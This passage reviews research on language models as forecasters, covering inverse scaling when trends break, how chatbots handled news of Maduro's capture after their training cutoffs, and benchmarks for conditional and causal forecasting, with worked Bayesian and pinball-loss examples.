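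The shape of a trend can greatly affect the size of the error when it breaks. If 100 daily cases grow by 10% a day, there will be about 49 billion a day after 210 days, compared with 2,200 if they grow by 10 cases a day. A model that extends either trend will be wrong after a crash, but by at most about 2,000 cases if the growth was linear and by billions if it was exponential. A weaker model that misses the exponential pattern and predicts only slightly more cases than now avoids the larger error by accident.

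No simulated population had more than a million people, so a forecast of billions of cases is absurd to anyone who knows the numbers describe an epidemic. Even without an intervention, an epidemic slows as it runs out of people to infect. The models received only a list of numbers, which could equally have described something with no such limit.

The paper reports inconsistent results for the control, in which straight-line growth ends in a crash. The correlation is +0.61 in the main text, null at all horizons in one appendix, and +0.52 in another, which also gives +0.70 for a version with a permanent drop. The more capable models did not do worse in any of these versions. A more serious gap is the lack of a test in which fast growth continues. Such a test would measure how much the more capable models gain by following a trend that lasts, although Merrill and colleagues expected it to show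 no effect and thought it would add little. Anyone choosing between forecasters would need to weigh that gain against the models' losses when a trend breaks.

### Size and post-training in one family

Models from different developers differ in size, data and training method, so a correlation across them can't show which of these matters. Merrill and colleagues therefore compared the "base" and "instruct" versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 at two sizes, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. The base versions have only learned to continue text, while the instruct versions have had further training to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model only the list of numbers from each of 100 synthetic epidemics and had it continue each list ten times. The table gives each model's median CRPS over the epidemics, calculated from these continuations.

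| Version | 16 days ahead | 90 days ahead | 210 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion, base | 1,300 | 270 | 190 |
| 70 billion, instruct | 1,000 | 310 | 230 |
| 405 billion, base | 1,500 | 550 | 680 |
| 405 billion, instruct | 1,500 | 9,400 | 23,000 |

The versions were about equally accurate 16 days ahead. At 210 days, the larger model forecast worse than the smaller one, and further training made the larger model's forecasts much worse. Further training raised the CRPS at least tenfold in 63% of the epidemics for the larger model and in 41% for the smaller one. On series that rose steadily without a crash, all four medians were between 5 and 7.

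The paper emphasises averages that leave out the most extreme series at both ends. For the large instruct model, that average is about 36 quadrillion daily cases, which mainly shows that some continuations grew without limit. The medians are better evidence because a few such series can't change them much, and they still differ a hundredfold between the two instruct models.

The experiment also makes it less likely that the five-quantile format caused the earlier results, since the Llama models didn't output any quantiles. But it covers only two model sizes in one family, and few people would use an instruct model by giving it a bare list of numbers. Further training combines several methods, so the result doesn't show which of them makes the forecasts worse. Some earlier evidence supports an effect of this kind. Merrill and colleagues cite 2023 work by Gruver and colleagues in which a chat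 version of Llama 2 had a worse CRPS on numerical series than the base version.

### Epidemics, house prices and hyperinflation

Merrill and colleagues then turned to real data, again giving the models only numbers.

| Series | Cases | Forecast horizon | Correlation of capability with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 cases | 60 countries | 30 to 210 days | −0.54 |
| US house prices from December 2005 | 19 metropolitan areas | 36 months | −0.67 |
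| Consumer prices in hyperinflation | 12 episodes | 12 to 48 months | −0.59 |
| Measles cases, 1928–1962 | 1,339 seasons in individual states | 20 weeks | −0.41 |
| Influenza, recent seasons | 50 regional seasons | pooled | +0.14, not significant |

The researchers chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation data because they knew the trends had broken, which raises the forecaster's dilemma again. Suppose that cases in the disease example will instead either reach 50,000 or crash to 500. If there is a 20% chance that growth continues, a 90th percentile of 50,000 has an expected pinball loss of 3,960 and a 90th percentile of 5,000 has one of 8,460. If the chance is 5%, the expected losses are about 4,700 and 2,450. They are equal at 10%. An observer who looks only at crashes will always prefer the lower forecast, even when the chance of continued growth justified the higher one.

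Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that these three datasets can't show how often models would fail in practice. They rely on measles records for that, using every pre-vaccine season with enough data and a peak of at least 50 cases. The models saw 12 weeks of data starting in late summer. The correlation was +0.64 for forecasts two weeks ahead, crossed zero at around eight weeks and was −0.42 at 16. The measles result is the strongest real-world result because the researchers didn't select seasons by how sharply cases fell.

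It is less clear that this happened for the reason they give. They say that more capable models' high 90th percentiles worsened their scores in the many routine seasons with low outcomes. But in forecasts made 16 weeks ahead, on average only 21% of outcomes were below the models' 90th percentiles, and only 10% were below their medians. So most forecasts were too low, and outcomes can't usually have been far below the 90th percentile.

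A small number of enormous forecasts would explain both facts. At least three models had an average CRPS above 100,000 cases at this horizon, compared with about 400 for three Mistral models. Across 1,339 seasons, a model that normally scores 400 would average 100,000 if a single forecast had a CRPS of about 133 million. Ranking the models limits how much one terrible model can affect the correlation, but a single terrible forecast can still greatly lower a model's rank. The result also depends on the Mistral models, which are only moderately capable but forecast well. Without them, the correlation at 16 weeks is −0.20 and no longer significant.

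Rare explosions are still a failure, and a health agency that received one would have reason to distrust the system. But they need a different fix from a general tendency to forecast too high, since a check against the state's population would catch many of them. The Llama medians suggest that the problem isn't always rare, at least when a large instruct model continues bare numbers. Reporting each model's median CRPS on measles alongside the average would help distinguish rare explosions from a general tendency to forecast too high.

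The researchers used influenza to test the proposed cause. They had specified in advance that the effect needs fast growth and a possible collapse. Even the most explosive flu epidemics in their data overshot by a median factor of only three, so they expected no inverse scaling and found none. But with 27 models, a correlation of +0.14 is compatible with anything from roughly −0.25 to +0.5, and a further test on flu epidemics from 1919 to 1951 (+0.22) used only seven models.

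### Telling the model what the numbers are

Merrill and colleagues first gave the models a vague warning that the trend might or might not continue. This made little difference for COVID-19 or hyperinflation, but the correlation for house prices weakened to −0.26. They then told the models what they were forecasting, as a user normally would, and the effects varied more. When the prompt named COVID-19 and gave the country and start date, the correlation rose from −0.49 to +0.39. Naming the subject raised the correlation by 0.86 for house prices, making it positive, by 0.36 for measles and by 0.24 for the synthetic epidemics. It didn't change the correlation for hyperinflation.

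The improvements for COVID-19 and house prices may come partly from memory. The models had learned from text written after both events, and "house prices in this city up to December 2005" is enough to cue what they learned about the crash. The same kind of leak affects backtests, and it would not help a model forecast a new epidemic.

A second measles test avoids most of this problem. The researchers added one sentence saying the numbers described a communicable disease in a population, without naming the disease, state or year. The correlation went from −0.50 to −0.08 at 20 weeks, but only from −0.49 to −0.39 at 12 weeks. General knowledge about epidemics seems to have helped the more capable models, mostly at 20 weeks, when the outbreak was most likely to be over.

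Missing knowledge doesn't explain the hyperinflation result. When the researchers asked four models what was happening to the economy in each of the 12 episodes, 46 of the 48 answers identified the inflationary crisis. The other two were about Indonesia before 1997, when the crisis had not yet begun.

This knowledge can have little effect on a forecast. Given Brazilian prices from the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that hyperinflation might stabilise through a currency reform and that this added uncertainty on the downside. It then wrote "But following the trend..." and gave medians about seven million times the actual outcome. Because growth compounds, overestimating the monthly growth factor by 39% produces an error of that size over 48 months, the longest horizon in the test.

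A forecaster who thinks a reform is unlikely can reasonably mention it, keep the median on the trend, and allow for the reform in the lower quantiles. But a median seven million times too high also requires the trend to continue or accelerate for years, and the possible reform was only one reason to doubt that. This is a single example, and a model's written explanation may not describe how it arrived at its numbers, but the example does show that a model can generate the relevant objection and still produce a forecast that ignores it.

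### Reasoning, tools and the choice of models

In most of the tests on synthetic and real series, the models ran with minimal reasoning, writing little or no working before they answered. Merrill and colleagues reply that this should have weakened the effect. In the Freeciv test, where models used their default settings, the correlation at 210 turns was −0.56 among the 11 models that reasoned and −0.42 among all 28. The correlation was −0.73 when the researchers considered only quantities that can fall and adjusted for scale.

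These comparisons show that inverse scaling can occur among models that reason, but they are weak evidence that reasoning makes it stronger. The −0.56 correlation was not statistically significant, and the correlation was −0.79 among the six models that support reasoning but ran without it. A better test compares the same models with and without reasoning, so the researchers reran Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 on 300 measles series with extended reasoning. At 16 weeks, their CRPS changed by between −22 and +4 cases, from levels between 520 and 628. GPT-5.1 improved more at 8 and 12 weeks, by about 44 cases. Reasoning made little difference at 16 weeks, but in this test the models were told what the numbers represented, and the inverse scaling was already weak.

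The models also worked without tools. With a few lines of code, a model could fit a curve that levels off, simulate an epidemic in a limited population, or check whether its forecast exceeds the number of people alive. Even taking the median of several runs, as the Metaculus bots do, would discard a single explosive forecast, but it would not correct a mistake that most runs share.

The researchers had better answers to the objection that their 28 models are an odd collection. For the Freeciv quantities that can fall, the correlation strengthened from −0.51 to −0.76 when they adjusted for developer, and it was −0.80 among the ten OpenAI models alone. For all Freeciv quantities, the correlation was −0.68 when they kept only the most capable model from each of 16 groups of closely related models. It was also negative in all 10,000 random selections of one model per group.

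### Newer models in the same game

The paper appeared in May 2026, and developers have since released models more capable than any it tested. *CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven language models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in a modified version of Freeciv. Like the earlier paper, it asked for five quantiles. The forecasts covered 11 quantities at horizons of 60 to 300 turns, and all the models reasoned before answering. More capable models forecast better. The rank correlation between a general capability index and the forecasting score was +0.84 in the standard games, +0.67 when the models saw only what one civilization could see, and +0.92 in games with different rules and map sizes.

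This is not a replication, because Li and colleagues changed several things at once. The models received more information, including each civilization's current aims, and the test covered 475 games instead of 11. The scoring also penalized explosive forecasts much less. For money and population, it used the logarithms of the forecast and the outcome. If the outcome is 500, the pinball loss is 0.23 for a 90th percentile of 5,000 and 0.46 for one of 50,000. The higher forecast's loss is twice as large, whereas without logarithms it would be 11 times as large. Even a forecast of 50 million has a loss of only 1.15. They also limited how badly a model could score on each group of quantities in a game.

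The opposite results could mean that newer models have stopped making these errors, much as performance recovered on many of the earlier inverse-scaling tasks. They could also mean that the errors barely affect the new score. Rescoring the older forecasts on a logarithmic scale would help decide between the two. If the correlation turned positive, the reversal would depend mainly on how much a score penalises explosive forecasts.

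Neither the ordinary CRPS nor a logarithmic score is right for every use. A hospital that prepares beds in proportion to the 90th percentile wastes ten times as much on a forecast of 50,000 patients as on one of 5,000, and a logarithmic score would understate that difference. The ordinary CRPS treats a forecast of 50 million patients as a thousand times worse than one of 50,000. That overstates the harm, because in a city of one million someone would notice the mistake and discard the forecast. The most dangerous forecasts may be those that are several times too high but still look plausible, and a single forecast of 50 million can outweigh all of them in an average score.

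## How do language models treat news that contradicts their training?

The models that overshot on measles and house prices had to anticipate a break. Forecasting is easier once a break has happened and is in the news, but the forecaster must still accept that the event is real and change the forecast by the right amount. A language model gets news from after its training cutoff only through the prompt, where that news competes with what the model learned in training.

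### How far a forecast should move

Bayes' rule gives the right amount:

odds after the news = odds before × P(news | event) / P(news | no event)

Suppose a forecaster gives a 2% chance that a coup is under way. A newspaper then reports troops around the presidential palace, and such a report is 20 times as likely if there is a coup as if there isn't. The odds rise from 2:98 to 40:98, which is a probability of 29%. Moving only to 4% would be too small a revision, and jumping to 90% would be too large, even if the coup turns out to be real.

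The factor of 20 already allows for false reports. For example, the newspaper might run the story in 90% of coups and, by mistake, in 4.5% of cases without one. If a careless website also runs it in 90% of coups but in 30% of cases without one, the factor is 3 and the probability rises only to about 6%. A second newspaper with its own reporters would multiply the odds by 20 again, bringing the probability to 89%. If the second newspaper only copied the first, the probability should stay at 29%.

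### Accuracy after the training cutoff

In 2021, Lazaridou and colleagues showed that language models get worse at predicting text the longer after their training period it was written, according to *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026). To measure the effect on forecasts, Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, had language models turn daily news from 2020 to 2024 into 31,510 questions. Eight models answered the questions without searching. The table gives the accuracy of three of them on multiple-choice questions, where guessing would get 25%.

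| Model | Training cutoff | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | 77% | 78% | 74% | 69% | 62% |
| GPT-4 | April 2023 | 71% | 71% | 67% | 56% | 52% |
| Llama-3-8B | March 2023 | 52% | 54% | 51% | 48% | 47% |

Questions from before the cutoff mostly test memory, so a drop at the cutoff is unsurprising. But Claude also lost 5 points between 2022 and 2023, before its cutoff. Dai and colleagues found that all the models began to decline faster around September 2021, and suggested that this was because training data contain less text about later months. The later questions may also have been harder. Refusals counted as errors, which is why Mixtral fell to 36% on true-or-false questions, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

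Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, removed the effect of difficulty. They trained a small language model on web text from each year, tested it on text from every year, and calculated its excess loss:

ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

L(s, t) is the loss on text from year t of a model trained on text from year s. The excess loss compares losses on text from the same year, so the difficulty of that year's text cancels out. It grew smoothly with the gap between the training and test years, and it was larger when models were tested on text from after their training year than on text from before it. Part of the shift in web text comes from how people collect it. The sharpest change was in 2017, when the archive behind these collections began to cover many more websites.

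Much of the drop in performance after a model's training cutoff seems to occur because the model hasn't memorized the answers, not because it forecasts less well. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. GPT-5.1, with a cutoff in September 2024, had a Brier score of 0.204. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran to about the end of that year, had a better score of 0.136, even though it was instructed to use only knowledge from before 2023. On questions from after both cutoffs, GPT-5.1 was slightly better. *Test of Time* (2025) offers similar evidence. Accuracy fell after the cutoff on fill-in-the-blank questions copied from scientific papers, but not on reasoning questions that a language model had written from the same papers.

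In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) tested four Claude models on 3,000 questions from the betting site Polymarket. The models scored slightly better on questions settled from 30 June 2025 onwards than on those settled before 2025. However, three of the models had training data that ran past 30 June, in one case to January 2026, and this data may have contained some of the answers. The fourth, Opus 4.1, had a cutoff in March 2025, and its Brier score also improved, from 0.211 to 0.183. But the two sets contain different questions, and many such markets are probably too obscure for a model to remember. Events that attracted more betting were no harder to predict than others before the cutoff but became harder after it. This suggests that models may do poorly on unprecedented events, which tend to be prominent.

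The gap can also be much longer. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a language model trained only on text from before 1931 and measures how surprising short descriptions of historical events are to it. The surprise rose after the cutoff, especially for events in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off, according to Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts*. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that the model described a second world war as unlikely. Many people in 1930 would have made the same wrong forecast.

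When Dai and colleagues gave models five retrieved news articles per question, newer articles generally raised accuracy, but accuracy still fell over the years. Giving Llama-3-8B only articles published before its own training cutoff could make it less accurate than giving it none. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) found that large forecasting gaps remained even after models received relevant scientific knowledge from before the cutoff.

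### Chatbots and the capture of Maduro

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and flew him out of the country. WIRED's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees* reports how the free versions of four chatbots answered that morning when asked why this had happened. Gemini confirmed the attack and cited 15 sources. Claude first wrote that this had not happened as of its cutoff, then searched and summarised the news with links to its sources. ChatGPT wrote "That didn't happen" and suggested that sensational headlines and misinformation had confused the user. Perplexity, which sells itself as a search service, also rejected the premise. The company later explained that its system had classified the question as "likely fraud" and sent it to a weaker model.

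WIRED called the denials expected behaviour, because ChatGPT 5.1's training data ended in September 2024. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) treats them as a product defect. When CJR's researchers asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, it searched the web and answered correctly, and OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days. CJR concludes that ChatGPT was inconsistent in deciding when to search. This is the better explanation, since Claude's and Gemini's training data were also too old. But each test was a single question, and by 5 January there was far more coverage to find. WIRED's account also doesn't establish whether ChatGPT searched that morning and found nothing useful, or never searched. A reader on the discussion site Slashdot reported getting an up-to-date answer from ChatGPT that afternoon.

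Claude's initial doubt was reasonable because Claude then searched for the news. Suppose the chance that the United States had captured Maduro since the model's cutoff was 0.1%, and that people are 50 times likelier to ask about such a capture if it has happened. Being asked about it then raises the probability to about 5%, which is too low to accept the premise but too high to deny it, especially when a search takes seconds. The flat denials were worse than ignorance because users who had read accurate news were told they had probably been misled.

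### When doubt is right

False material about the same event was also spreading. *After Nicolás Maduro's capture, AI-generated images and videos go viral* (Tuquero, 2026) describes a fabricated image of Maduro escorted by soldiers in fatigues, which the agents holding him did not wear. A chatbot that accepted everything it read could have confirmed the capture but got the details wrong.

A model cannot check an event after its training cutoff from memory alone, so real surprises and fabricated ones look alike to it. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) tested whether four models could tell the two apart and found that a forecaster that dropped every passage the models flagged as fabricated would lose at least a third of its genuine news. Yet when models were making forecasts instead of judging articles, their forecasts tended to follow false articles.

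Language models may also ignore where an article comes from. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, tested forecasters built on small models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The same articles moved forecasts by almost the same amount whether they were labeled as coming from a major news agency or an obscure website. In the coup example, such a forecaster would give the careful newspaper and the careless website nearly equal weight.

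Rejection of a supplied document seems less common. When Dai and colleagues gave models the article containing the answer, accuracy approached 90%. Most models still did somewhat worse on later questions. The researchers attribute this to outdated internal representations, though harder questions could have the same effect. These were ordinary news questions, so the result doesn't show what happens when an article contradicts a claim repeated thousands of times in a model's training data. It does suggest that the chatbots' denials had more to do with missing documents than with rejecting documents they were given.

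### Too little revision and too much

In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) collected 1,613 pairs, each made up of a Metaculus question and a later news item. Six open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, forecast each question as of the day it was posted and again with the news. The researchers compared the change in each model's forecast with the change in the Metaculus crowd's forecast. This avoids penalising a model for an event that nobody could yet have known about, but it assumes that the crowd revised correctly.

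The models changed their forecasts in the same direction as the crowd in only 22% to 35% of cases. Choosing at random between "up", "down" and "no change" would match the crowd a third of the time. When asked directly which way the news should move the forecast, the best model agreed with the crowd in 49% of cases. Its agreement fell to 44% when it was given all the news since the question was posted instead of only the latest item.

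Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models respond far too little to news, but their evidence more strongly supports the broader claim that the models revise their forecasts poorly. The models stated probabilities on a scale from 1 to 10, so they couldn't express a change of two or three percentage points, and an unchanged forecast counted as wrong if the crowd's forecast changed at all. A model's change typically differed from the crowd's by about 0.16, which could result from revising too little or too much. The researchers also converted the crowd's probabilities to a scale on which certainty is 0.73, which makes the sizes of the changes hard to compare.

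Lu and Zhang found the opposite problem in models of similar size. On 500 questions, one model's average forecast rose from 33% without news to 49% with genuine retrieved news, although only 15% of the events happened. Its Brier score worsened from 0.159 to 0.250, while always answering 15% would have scored 0.127. Forecasts rose with the number of articles, which is a mistake if the articles repeat one another or if journalists write about a possible merger whether or not it is likely to go ahead.

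Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, tested the larger models GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model answered 150 questions from the first seven months of 2025, both without news and with up to ten news snippets from before the question was written. The following results are accuracies averaged over the four models.

| Subject | Without news | With news |
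|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Finance | 47% | 59% |
| All | 64% | 62% |

News made almost no difference overall. With only 25 questions per subject, one model's accuracy has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so the differences between subjects may be partly chance. The study's Brier scores are even less reliable. GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitical questions correctly but had a Brier score of 0.40. If its probabilities had matched its answers, its score would have been at most 0.34, since a right answer scores at most 0.25 and a wrong one at most 1. Models probably sometimes gave their confidence in their answer instead of the probability of "yes", which is used to calculate the score.

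Karkar and Chopra describe three failure modes in the models' written reasoning. The first is recency bias, in which the latest headlines outweigh longer experience. After reading about record highs, one model raised its probability that the S&P 500 share index would be above 6,050 on 13 June from 34% to 54%. The index fell short, but a single outcome can't show that 54% was too high. By Bayes' rule, the increase would be justified if such headlines were 2.3 times as likely when the answer was "yes" as when it was "no", which isn't absurd.

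Models are easier to criticise when they give rumours too much weight. One model was 85% confident that US tariffs on China would not exceed 150% by the end of June. After reading headlines that such an increase was likely, it became 65% confident that they would. This revision is right only if such headlines are more than ten times as likely to appear when an increase is coming as when it isn't. Speculation about tariffs is common even when no increase follows, so a ratio that high is hard to justify.

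In definition drift, the news changes how a model interprets the question. One question was whether applications for MATS would open in March. Without news, a model correctly treated MATS as an academic programme and answered "yes". With news, it answered "no", because the search had returned mostly articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show. The model had good evidence about the wrong event, and more articles about the trucking show would only have made it more confident.

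### What search has fixed

Systems that search can now report an event that happened hours ago, as Claude and Gemini did. The leading forecasting systems also retrieve news, and since they match Metaculus's Pros, they probably revise their forecasts better than the small models in these studies. Of Karkar and Chopra's four models, only GPT-5 became more accurate with news, and it answered just five more of 150 questions correctly. Researchers have largely not yet tested whether the systems of late 2026 revise by the right amount after a real surprise.

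Search also works worst in the first hours after an event, when older reports far outnumber new ones. On the morning of Maduro's capture, nearly every article about his presidency described him as in power. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that articles a few years old often confused models even when the prompt included the articles' dates. A single new report can make thousands of previously accurate articles out of date, but it could also be false, so a system has to allow for both possibilities.

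## Can language models say what would happen if things were different?

A government considering a tax cut wants to know what the economy would do with the cut and without it. News reports can't settle this, because only one of the two will happen. The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts such questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactuals. A conditional forecast, at the level of association, gives the probability of B if we observe A. A causal forecast, at the level of intervention, gives the probability of B if someone brought A about and left other things as they are. A counterfactual describes what would have happened in a particular case had something been different.

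### An election and an economy

Astral Codex Ten uses an American election to illustrate the problem. A bad economy in 2027 may well be more likely after a Democratic victory in 2026 than after a Democratic defeat, because a bad economy turns voters against the party in power and can last beyond the election. But a voter can't tell from this correlation whether a Democratic victory would hurt the economy.

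Suppose there are 1,000 elections, 400 of them in a bad economy and 600 in a good one. The opposition wins 75% of the elections in a bad economy and 25% of those in a good one. Whoever wins, a bad economy has a 70% chance of still being bad a year later, and a good one has a 20% chance of turning bad.

| Economy before | Winner | Elections | Economy bad a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Opposition | 300 | 210 |
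| Bad | Government | 100 | 70 |
| Good | Opposition | 150 | 30 |
| Good | Government | 450 | 90 |

The conditional forecast counts only the elections that the opposition won:

P(bad | win) = (210 + 30) / (300 + 150) = 53%

After a government victory, the figure is 160 out of 550, or 29%. An opposition victory therefore appears to harm the economy, although the winner has no effect on it in this example.

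Pearl writes do(win) for an outside intervention that makes the opposition win. The intervention doesn't change the economy before the election, so 40% of the elections still take place in a bad one:

P(bad | do(win)) = 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20% = 40%

The probability of a bad economy under do(lose) is also 40%. Even if the opposition's policies cut this risk by ten percentage points in every case, a bad economy would still follow 43% of its victories, compared with 29% of the government's. A voter who relied on the conditional forecast would therefore reject policies that make a bad economy less likely.

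Suppose that in one election the economy was good, the opposition won, and a year later the economy was bad. The table doesn't determine whether the economy would also have been bad if the government had won. It would have been if all such downturns come from shocks that would have hit either party, such as a foreign banking crisis. But if each party's policies cause downturns in different circumstances, a government win would have avoided this one. Both explanations fit the 20% under either winner, much as equal recovery rates with and without a drug fit both a useless drug and one that saves some patients and harms others. A forecaster would have to find out what happened in this case, such as whether foreign banks failed, and then work out what would follow if only the winner changed.

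The calculation for do(win) is an average of conditional forecasts. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that causal forecasts are basically combinations of conditional ones, and that an AI could include far more variables than people have the patience for. Even ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations. At least one company already tries something like this. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* describes separate functions for conditions the user only observes and choices the user controls. There are no studies of how well this approach works.

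Adding variables can also make the answer worse. Suppose an opposition victory leads businesses to invest less, and this causes downturns. A forecaster who compares victories and defeats at the same level of investment will find no effect, because holding investment fixed removes it. To avoid this mistake, the forecaster must already know that the election affects investment, so the method requires some causal knowledge.

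### Questions that supply the causes

The election example states what affects what and gives all the probabilities. CLadder, a benchmark from 2023, asks questions of this type, which Lee and colleagues describe as formal inference over toy graphs. In other benchmarks, the model has to find the causes itself. According to Li and colleagues, Corr2Cause tests whether a model can infer causes from a description of statistics, and CausaLab lets it look for causes interactively in a synthetic laboratory.

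Someone who can't solve such problems will struggle with harder ones, but solving them is weak evidence of skill at real forecasting. A real forecaster has to estimate the 70% and the 20%, and work out whether anything else affects both the vote and the economy. A model could do the arithmetic perfectly and still overlook one such factor, the state of the economy before the election.

Researchers can also test models by changing a familiar rule. In 2023, Wu and colleagues gave language models tasks such as adding numbers in base nine, where 27 + 15 is 43 instead of 42. The models often handled the changed rules but did consistently worse than with the usual ones. This suggests that they relied partly on patterns specific to familiar versions of the tasks. The drop doesn't show that they were only repeating memorized answers, since most people would also make more mistakes in base nine.

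Those models came before the current reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. CivWorldBench, the strategy-game test by Li and colleagues, gives a partial update. Eleven reasoning models had to use a game's history to classify its hidden settings, which control how often disasters strike, how fast cities grow and how fast research proceeds. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and the estimated best possible score is 0.93, the top model scored 0.17. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.16 alone and 0.52 with software tools and a manual about the game. Wu and colleagues told their models which rule had changed, whereas these models had to discover the rules, as forecasters must after an unannounced change.

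### Conditional questions about real events

An earlier version of ForecastBench included "combination questions", which asked for the probabilities of all four yes-or-no combinations of two events (ForecastBench, 2025). In the election example, the right answers are 24% for an opposition victory and a bad economy, 21% for a victory and a good economy, 16% for a defeat and a bad economy, and 39% for a defeat and a good economy. The probability of a bad economy given an opposition victory is therefore 24 / (24 + 21), or 53%. However, if most of the paired events are unrelated, a forecaster can do well on these questions by forecasting each event separately and multiplying the probabilities.

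According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute found in about late 2025 that language models did significantly worse on conditional questions, and the models seemed not to fully understand them. This account is second-hand and includes no scores, so it doesn't establish how large the gap was. The experts expect conditional forecasting to improve gradually as models get better. In 2026 they thought AI was still worse at it than top superforecasters, but they wouldn't guess how it compared with an average smart person. The institute is working on a new benchmark.

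One way to misunderstand a conditional question is to give the probability that both events happen, which would be 24% in the election example instead of 53%. Li and colleagues describe a language model playing Freeciv that made a different mistake, treating a conditional probability of losing as a certainty. Claude Opus 5, acting as its adviser, corrected the mistake and had the player model spend its remaining gold on one fortified defender, which saved two cities.

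Instructions to reason conditionally may not help either. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) tested several prompts on 100 ForecastBench questions. A superforecaster's prompt based on conditional odds ratios worsened the Brier score by about 0.023, slightly more than the gap Bastani and colleagues reported that year between GPT-4.5 and superforecasters. These were ordinary questions and mid-2025 models, so the result shows only that a method designed by a good human forecaster can make a model's forecasts worse.

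Conditional forecasts are also slow to test, because they can be scored only if the condition comes true. If each condition has a 10% chance, researchers need about 1,000 questions to get 100 scores. Prediction markets similarly must refund bets on conditional forecasts when the condition fails. Tests therefore provide the least evidence about rare conditions, for which users may most need a forecast.

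### Only one history

Causal forecasts are harder to score than conditional ones. If the government cuts the tax, nobody will observe the same economy without the cut. Comparing countries that cut taxes with countries that didn't raises the problem with the election again, because the state of the economy may have influenced each country's decision.

A randomised trial solves this for averages. If a coin toss decides which patients get a drug, the patients' health can't influence who gets it, so P(recovery | drug) equals P(recovery | do(drug)). Researchers can have a model forecast the results of a trial published after the model's training cutoff. They can also use natural experiments, in which the coin toss is replaced by an accident or an arbitrary rule, such as a school's policy of admitting everyone above a certain exam mark.

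A model can still do well on such tests from memory, because many trials repeat earlier ones and have similar results. The tests also cover only changes that somebody has tried or that happened by accident, and they don't show what would have happened to a particular patient if things had been different.

### Replaying a game with one change

Researchers can go back and change one thing in a computer game. Lee and colleagues used ForecastBench-Sim, the simulation in which Merrill and colleagues found that more capable models did worse on broken trends. They copied saved Freeciv games, either switched a civilization's government to a republic or added 500 gold to its treasury, and let the computer continue. Each of nine models made one forecast without information about the change and another with it. For both changes, every model's forecasts were on average closer to the outcome with the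 information, with gains ranging from 0.013 to 0.062.

Gains this small may not require much causal understanding. In one sample game, the richest civilization had 455 gold when the forecasts began, so 500 more would have more than doubled its treasury. A model could improve its forecast of that treasury just by adding the gold.

Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't one of the nine, had a Brier score of 0.169 on its ordinary forecasts and 0.360 on its forecasts for the republic, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 50%. When the researchers replaced the republic with a condition that changed nothing, the score was 0.165. Lee and colleagues infer that the model responded to the content of the change and not just to the word "if". But the republic forecasts may have scored worse because the model responded badly to the change, or because the game became harder to predict.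 Scoring the original forecasts against the changed game would help distinguish these explanations. The researchers describe the pilots as demonstrations, not as a full test of causal forecasting.

Li and colleagues tested causal forecasts more thoroughly. They made eleven kinds of change, including to treasuries, cities, civilizations' personalities and the frequency of disasters. They paired each real change with a placebo, a change that should have little or no effect. If d is the actual effect of a change and d̂ the predicted effect, their score for the size of effects is

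1 − Σ|d̂ − d| / Σ|d|

A perfect forecaster scores 1, and one who always predicts no effect scores 0. Suppose a change gives a civilization 10 more cities than it would otherwise have had. Predicting 4 extra cities scores 0.4. Predicting 25 extra cities scores −0.5, even though the direction is right.

Higher is better in every column of the table. Guessing the direction of effects scores 0. Selectivity is 1 minus the ratio of the average size of the predicted effects of placebos to that of real changes.

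| Forecaster | Ordinary forecasts of quantities | Direction of effects | Size of effects | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 0.37 | 0.16 | −0.25 | −0.05 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.34 | 0.23 | −0.35 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | −0.08 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.27 | 0.28 | −0.60 | −0.02 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with manual and tools | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.86 |
| Estimated best possible | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.39 | 1.00 |

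Most of the eleven models predicted the direction of effects better than chance. If guessing is right half the time, Claude Opus 5's score corresponds to about 65% correct answers. But all eleven had negative scores for predicting the size of effects in these games, so they would have done better by always predicting no effect. Depending on the model, 17% to 35% of the predictions with the right direction were more than twice the actual effect. In games with different rules and map sizes, this share reached 44%.

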